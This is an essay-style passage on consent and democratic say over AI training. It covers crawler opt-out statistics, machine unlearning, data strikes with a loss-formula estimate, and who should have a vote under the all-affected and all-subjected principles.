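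Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites blocked OpenAI's training crawler by September 2025, including about a quarter of the top thousand. In November 2026, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) put the share at 16.8% of the sites in the top 10,000 whose robots.txt files it could read. It left out 715 sites that refused to provide the file. The official standard allows a crawler to treat such a site as having no restrictions, so even a site that turns the crawler away completely has not formally objected.

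News sites refuse much more often. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reports that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler in January 2026. Some publishers refuse in order to bargain. The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, a pattern Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements.

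Refusing AI training can hurt a small site, because some crawlers gather pages for both training and search, and a site that blocks them may disappear from search results. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17% of the sites using Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, block AI training, while under 1% block search. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* announced that the company would honour a simpler way to refuse, a single robots.txt signal shared between developers. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic also back this voluntary scheme, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

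Counts of websites are a poor guide to how many people refuse, because one platform's default setting may apply to thousands of site owners. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines this problem. Liu et al. (2025) found strong demand for robots.txt among professional artists, but many didn't know about it or couldn't control the file on their own site. Figures for individual opt-outs are scarce. Very few copyright owners opted out of the Bartz settlement, but opting out meant giving up the payment, so this is weak evidence of how many would refuse training if refusing were free and easy. Loakman and Lin's survey suggests that the number could be large.

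Refusals can also change a model in ways the refusers would dislike. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites shut out at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared web collections from 2020 and 2025 and found that the share of text from highly factual news sources had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from hyperpartisan sources had risen. They can't attribute all of this to refusals, since the web itself also changed, and they found no decline in the text's educational quality. But a newspaper that refuses training in order to protect its journalism may make the model less reliable about the news.

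### Removing data after training

A refusal that arrives after training is much harder to honour. The only sure method is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. Developers train from scratch anyway when they build a completely new model, so a late refusal could take effect then, but many new versions start from an old model's weights. For Apertus 1.5, for example, Xu and colleagues left recent objectors out of the new training data but started from the weights of the first version, whose training data reflected only the refusals in place in January 2025. Data from a site that first objected in 2026 may therefore still influence the model.

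Researchers have developed faster methods, called machine unlearning. These typically train the model a little more so that it becomes less likely to reproduce the unwanted material but stays good at everything else. This may hide the material without removing it. Zhang and colleagues tested such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) and found that models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. This rose to 83% when they stored the weights less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run.

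Researchers also disagree about what counts as unlearning. *Position* (2026) argues that they overuse the term for language models, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls for two terms instead of one. The difference matters to Ana, whose private letters went into a model. Undoing the effect of her letters wouldn't necessarily remove the facts in them, since the model may have learned the same facts from someone else. She would also want proof of the deletion, but researchers are still developing ways to provide it, as in *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026). In the meantime, a developer can block answers that reveal what she wrote, which would prevent much of the harm but leave the letters' effect on the model in place.

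### Data strikes

A large group that refuses might have an effect that one novelist can't. *Data Leverage* (2020) calls it a "data strike" when people withhold or delete data to pressure a company, perhaps with a union organising them. It doesn't give a share of contributors that would guarantee success, because the effect depends on the learning curve, which is how a model's performance changes with the amount of data it gets.

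For language models, a well-known formula gives a rough idea. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2022 to predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its number of weights *N* and training tokens *D*:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Take a model with 70 billion weights and ten trillion tokens, and suppose that some share of the text goes on strike.

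| Share of text withdrawn | Rise in loss | Size of a model trained on all the text with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.1% | 65 billion weights |
| 50% | 1.1% | 37 billion weights |
| 90% | 4.6% | 9 billion weights |

A strike by half of all contributors would thus set the developer back about as much as having to build a model roughly half the size. That would be inconvenient, but developers regularly release models of that size. The estimate applies the formula well beyond the range of the training runs used to derive it, and a later correction to the formula makes the losses about half as large. The estimate also assumes that the developer doesn't replace the missing text with synthetic text and that the strikers' text is much like everyone else's.

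A small strike could be very effective if the strikers' data is unlike everyone else's. A company that wants to transcribe te reo Māori needs recordings of people speaking it, and may not find enough if Te Hiku Media and a few other guardians refuse. The medical publishers in Fan and colleagues' study had a little of this leverage. Illustrators who draw in a common style have hardly any, because other people's pictures work almost as well.

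Published tests of refusal are mostly simulations. Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against recommender systems in 2019 and concluded that they could be effective. Other researchers study groups that change their data instead of withholding it. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes people who put a shared keyword in their résumés so that a company's model learns to associate it with a particular skill. Hardt and colleagues studied this tactic in 2023 and found that it could succeed with a very small fraction of contributors taking part. But these people aren't refusing, because the tactic requires their data to stay in the training set. Teaching a model to respond to a keyword also wouldn't stop it from competing with them.

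### Effects that don't depend on the refuser's data

These experiments all measure what models can do, and nobody has compared how two such models affect people after release. Still, some effects, but not all, clearly depend on a particular person's data. A model that has never been given the story about the man's illness can't repeat it, and one without recordings of a voice actor will be less able to imitate him. Refusing does protect people in these cases, as long as nobody has republished the material or gives it to the model later.

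Refusing offers much less protection from a model's guesses, as in the case of Rosa and Tom. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, gives an everyday example. Someone can turn off location tracking on social media, but their ride-hailing app still needs their location, and companies can combine data from several apps to fill the gap. Refusing protects least against competition, because a client who finds the generator's picture good enough doesn't care whose drawings it was trained on.

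If a developer can build nearly the same model from willing contributors' data alone, each person's consent controls the use of their own data but not the model's collective effects. The 700 permissions don't authorize what the model does to the illustrator, and the 200 people who refused couldn't have protected her. Refusing still matters, because Ana's letters are private whether or not leaving them out changes the model.

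The evidence for this condition is good when a developer leaves out only today's objectors and builds a small general-purpose model. It is weaker for models trained on openly licensed text, which have been comparable to those of 2023. There is no direct evidence for a leading commercial model trained only on text from people who agreed. Requiring agreement might remove far more than 8% of the text, and the people who agreed might differ from the rest in ways that the formula doesn't account for.

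A fair test would be to train two models at commercial scale with the same computing power, one on everything and one only on material whose owners had agreed to AI training. If the second model were so much worse at drawing or copywriting that clients kept hiring people, refusal would have changed the collective effects. A medical gap that kept widening with longer training, or a strike that forced a developer to abandon a product, would also count against the conclusion. Contributors would then hold something like a joint veto over the model's effects on everyone, including people who had hoped to benefit from it and had no data to withhold.

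## Who has to be asked, and about which decision

Even if contributors had a joint veto over a model, the junior copywriter who has never published anything would have no say. The company with 1,000 users could try to fix this by asking more people, but the result may then depend on whom it adds. Suppose it counts the 700 permissions as votes to release an image model and the 200 refusals as votes against, then polls three more groups. The figures for these groups are invented.

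| People on the list | Yes | No | Share in favour | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform users who answered | 700 | 200 | 78% | Release |
| Plus 1,000 illustrators and copywriters | 800 | 1,100 | 42% | Don't release |
| Plus 2,000 likely customers | 2,600 | 1,300 | 67% | Release |
| Plus 4,000 people in other countries | 3,600 | 4,300 | 46% | Don't release |

Each person's view is the same in every row, and the rule is always a simple majority. A better rule wouldn't settle which row is right, because you need a list of people before you can apply any aggregation rule.

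### The boundary problem

Political philosophers call the question of who should be included in a democratic decision the democratic boundary problem. A group can't settle its own membership by a vote, because it must know who its members are before it can vote. Another group could decide, but then somebody has to choose that group's members. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, notes that some philosophers therefore think any choice of members is largely arbitrary.

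But some lists are clearly worse than others. If every list were equally good, Rhodesia, which gave most of its Black population no effective vote, would count as a democracy. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, points out that most scholars reject that conclusion. To reject it, they need a principle for drawing up the list, and the two leading principles give very different answers about AI.

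### Everyone affected

According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace the idea in *The All-Affected Principle* to a maxim of Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. The principle explains why people might object if a neighbouring country built a nuclear power station just across the border without consulting them. Some versions apply to companies as well as governments.

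Goodin argues that this list has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which is nearly everyone. If the company asked only the people whom its decision would actually affect, it would have to know the result of the vote before it could tell who may vote. The illustrators, for example, would belong on the list only if the company released the model, because only then would they lose clients.

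The list grows again because somebody also chooses which options go to a vote. The company could have proposed a medical model instead, so patients have an interest in that choice. Almost anything could go on an agenda, so Goodin concludes that the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He accepts that this is impossible and instead suggests international rules under which outsiders could receive compensation for harm.

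Lin's *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* draws the same conclusion for AI. Lin argues that almost everyone should have some influence over AI because it shapes so much of modern life, but treats this as an aspiration rather than a workable procedure.

Miller questions whether being affected gives anyone a right to take part. A job candidate may care more than anyone else about who gets the job, but she can demand only fair consideration, not a seat on the selection committee. The illustrator who loses clients seems in a similar position. She can demand that somebody take her livelihood into account, but it doesn't follow that she should have a vote on the release. However, a selection committee ought to be impartial, and a company that profits from releasing a model isn't, so if she has no vote, she has good reason to want someone other than the company to consider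 her interests.

### Everyone subject to a power

The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or against whom it can be enforced. A national fishing quota, for example, affects foreign fishermen but binds only domestic ones. Miller explains that this difference might matter because people who live under enforceable rules risk domination by whoever makes them, and a vote gives them some protection.

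This list is shorter, but its limits are disputed too. In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin observes that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners for acts committed abroad, such as counterfeiting the state's currency. These claims might make nearly everyone subject to many states' laws. Miller replies that a law most foreigners will never encounter doesn't shape their lives in the way that matters. Andrić (2020) argues that the principle gives the wrong answer in some cases, whether "subjected" means legally bound or coerced.

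Applied to AI, the all-subjected principle gives people more say over laws than over companies' decisions. A company that releases an image model doesn't give orders to an illustrator, so under this principle she has no claim to vote on the release. But she lives under the laws that permit it, so she has a claim to vote for the legislature that makes them. Someone whose welfare payments depend on a model's output has a stronger case for a say in that use, because a public agency can enforce the result.

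### Five groups with different claims

Contributors, users, displaced workers, people abroad and future people can all appear on the list of those affected, but for different reasons.

Individual consent can deal with contributors' claims over their own data, but contributors might also claim a say in the model because they helped to make it. Fung and Gray describe a similar argument by the philosopher Laura Valentini, who lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but couldn't vote because she wasn't a citizen. Valentini thinks she was entitled to some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country, not simply because the result affected her. A volunteer who recorded phrases for Te Hiku Media could make much the same argument about its speech software. The argument is weaker for a novelist whose book a developer scraped, since she never joined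 a cooperative project.

Users can often avoid a model they dislike, while displaced workers can't avoid its effect on their jobs. As with ordinary competition, neither group has a right to block a release, but both can reasonably ask for a say in making the law.

People in other countries often have no vote on that law. Miller suggests that when the wrong people are making a decision, we can change who decides, where the decision applies or which issues it covers. For example, an American developer might write a rule about how its chatbot discusses suicide with teenagers in India. The developer could let Indians help write the rule, apply it only in the United States and let an Indian body write another, or leave the question to public authorities. Applying different rules in different countries works fairly well for a chatbot's behaviour but not for the decision to train, because the company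 either builds the model or doesn't.

Future people can't answer at all. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out doesn't violate the all-affected principle. A common argument for such a view is that large decisions change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. People who owe their existence to a decision can't easily say it made them worse off. This argument doesn't apply to a five-year-old who will look for a first job in fifteen years, because she already exists. An adult has to speak for her.

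### From the first proposal to the finished product

Asking the right people is of little use if the company asks them the wrong question. The 700 users gave permission to use their posts, but the company counted their answers as votes for release. An illustrator among them might accept $50 for a licence but vote against releasing the generator.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, identify decisions throughout AI development that they think the public should be able to influence. These decisions range from whether anyone should build a system for a given use to how the system behaves after release. They also think that while a person can decide whether to provide her own data, the people affected should decide together which kinds of data a system may use.

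The table compares these decisions with the arrangements discussed so far. A legislature could regulate any of them, so the table mentions law only where existing rules clearly apply.

| Decision | Arrangements that reach it |
|---|---|
| Whether to build a system for a particular use | Consent assemblies and purpose limitation, both still proposals |
| Which data to use | Individual consent, opt-outs, data trusts and associations, collective licences, Indigenous councils and guardians, consent assemblies, privacy and copyright law |
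| How to label the data | Paid raters supply judgements, but the developer sets their task |
| Which model design to use | None directly |
| What training should optimise | None directly |
| Which values to train into the model | Public input, so far mostly advisory |
| Whether the finished model is fit for release | The EU's rules on systemic risk, in part |
| How the model behaves in use | Public input through written principles, and conditions in data agreements |

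Most of the arrangements concern data. They help Ana, who wants to keep her letters private, but do little for the copywriter, who cares whether the company builds and releases a writing model at all. The public has the least influence over some of the decisions with the widest effects.

Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people could approve a system on conditions instead of voting yes or no. For example, before a company builds software to filter job applications, people could set a maximum level of bias and forbid the software's use if tests show more. Each use would need its own approval. Patients could approve the model that detects depression for a clinical study, but job applicants would have to be among those asked before an employer used it on interviews. Like purpose limitation, this works less well for a general-purpose model.

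Bachmann and colleagues want to include everyone affected, but they acknowledge that they haven't specified who the stakeholders are. They also propose a deliberative council that could decide how much weight each group gets, but someone would have to choose the council, which raises the boundary problem again.

### Making the task manageable

Asking eight billion people about every choice in training is impossible, and supporters of public participation don't usually propose it. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, proposes that residents set a system's objectives and acceptable risks while experts handle the technical details. Residents can similarly decide whether they want a bridge, and how safe it should be, without choosing the steel. The proposal would also require more participation for riskier systems.

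Another way to limit the task is to give more weight to people with more at stake. In the third row of the first table, 67% favour release. If each illustrator's and copywriter's answer counted five times, support would fall to 38%. Any weight above about 2.6 would reverse the decision. Weighting therefore doesn't avoid the dispute about the list. Leaving someone off gives them a weight of zero, and whoever chooses the other weights can also determine the result.

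People could instead set the weights themselves. Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. An illustrator could use most of hers on decisions about image generators and none on those about coding assistants. Nobody would have to measure her stake, but someone threatened by several decisions would have less voting power to use on each.

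Delegation saves people time. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators could represent the public on technical matters. Like tribal councils, these bodies would have to show that they speak for the people they claim to represent.

The list would also be shorter if people had a say only over the gravest effects, such as threats to health, liberty or livelihood. Readers who find new novels dull would then be left off. But a vote may be poor protection for people with a great deal to lose. In the third row, the illustrators and copywriters are on the list but still lose. Fung and Gray report that the political theorist Anna Stilz makes this objection about minorities such as the Navajo, who may lack the votes to defend their interests in a larger electorate. The man whose sister wrote about his illness needs an enforceable rule against disclosing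 it more than he needs one vote among thousands.

### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

Some critics think that giving more people a say in more decisions about AI is a mistake, even where it is feasible. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that AI doesn't need this kind of legitimation, that existing institutions already govern much of it, and that participation takes resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also thinks broader participation is morally short-sighted and the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the officials and agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

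His first objection is based on the idea that AI affects people as part of an institution. If a welfare office uses a model to reject claims, the office needs legitimacy, and the model is one of its tools. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) reply that social networks and search engines have such pervasive effects only because of their algorithms. The same is true of chatbots. A company that sets a chatbot's rules on suicide affects its users directly, with no welfare office or hospital in between.

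Himmelreich's worry about what participation requires is harder to dismiss. The people with most reason to take part often "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital", so a process open to everyone may favour those who are already powerful. Wielinga and Buijsman propose paying participants, which would help a cleaner attend a weekend meeting but wouldn't give her the connections of a technology company.

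Majority voting could also make discrimination worse. Lin points out that this objection applies mainly to systems that only count votes, and sees more promise in mini-publics, though a well-run panel can also reach an unjust decision.

Wielinga and Buijsman argue that passing a law that requires AI-generated text to carry a watermark wouldn't mean that the public had approved replacing translators with AI. They are right, but they go too far in concluding that any dominating influence that no law specifically allows requires further democratic decision-making. By that standard, office workers might have been entitled to a vote on the introduction of spreadsheets. The translators can reasonably ask that some public body have the power to consider their situation and change the rules.

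An accountable regulator could do that without asking everyone about every model, so Himmelreich's alternative is more attractive than a permanent series of votes. But the regulator would need power over the decision to build or release a model, not only over the use of data. It would also have to do more than hold hearings. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that public agencies have become good at recording communities' views on AI without letting those views limit what the agencies do. A copywriter who testifies at such a hearing has been asked but gains no influence over the model.
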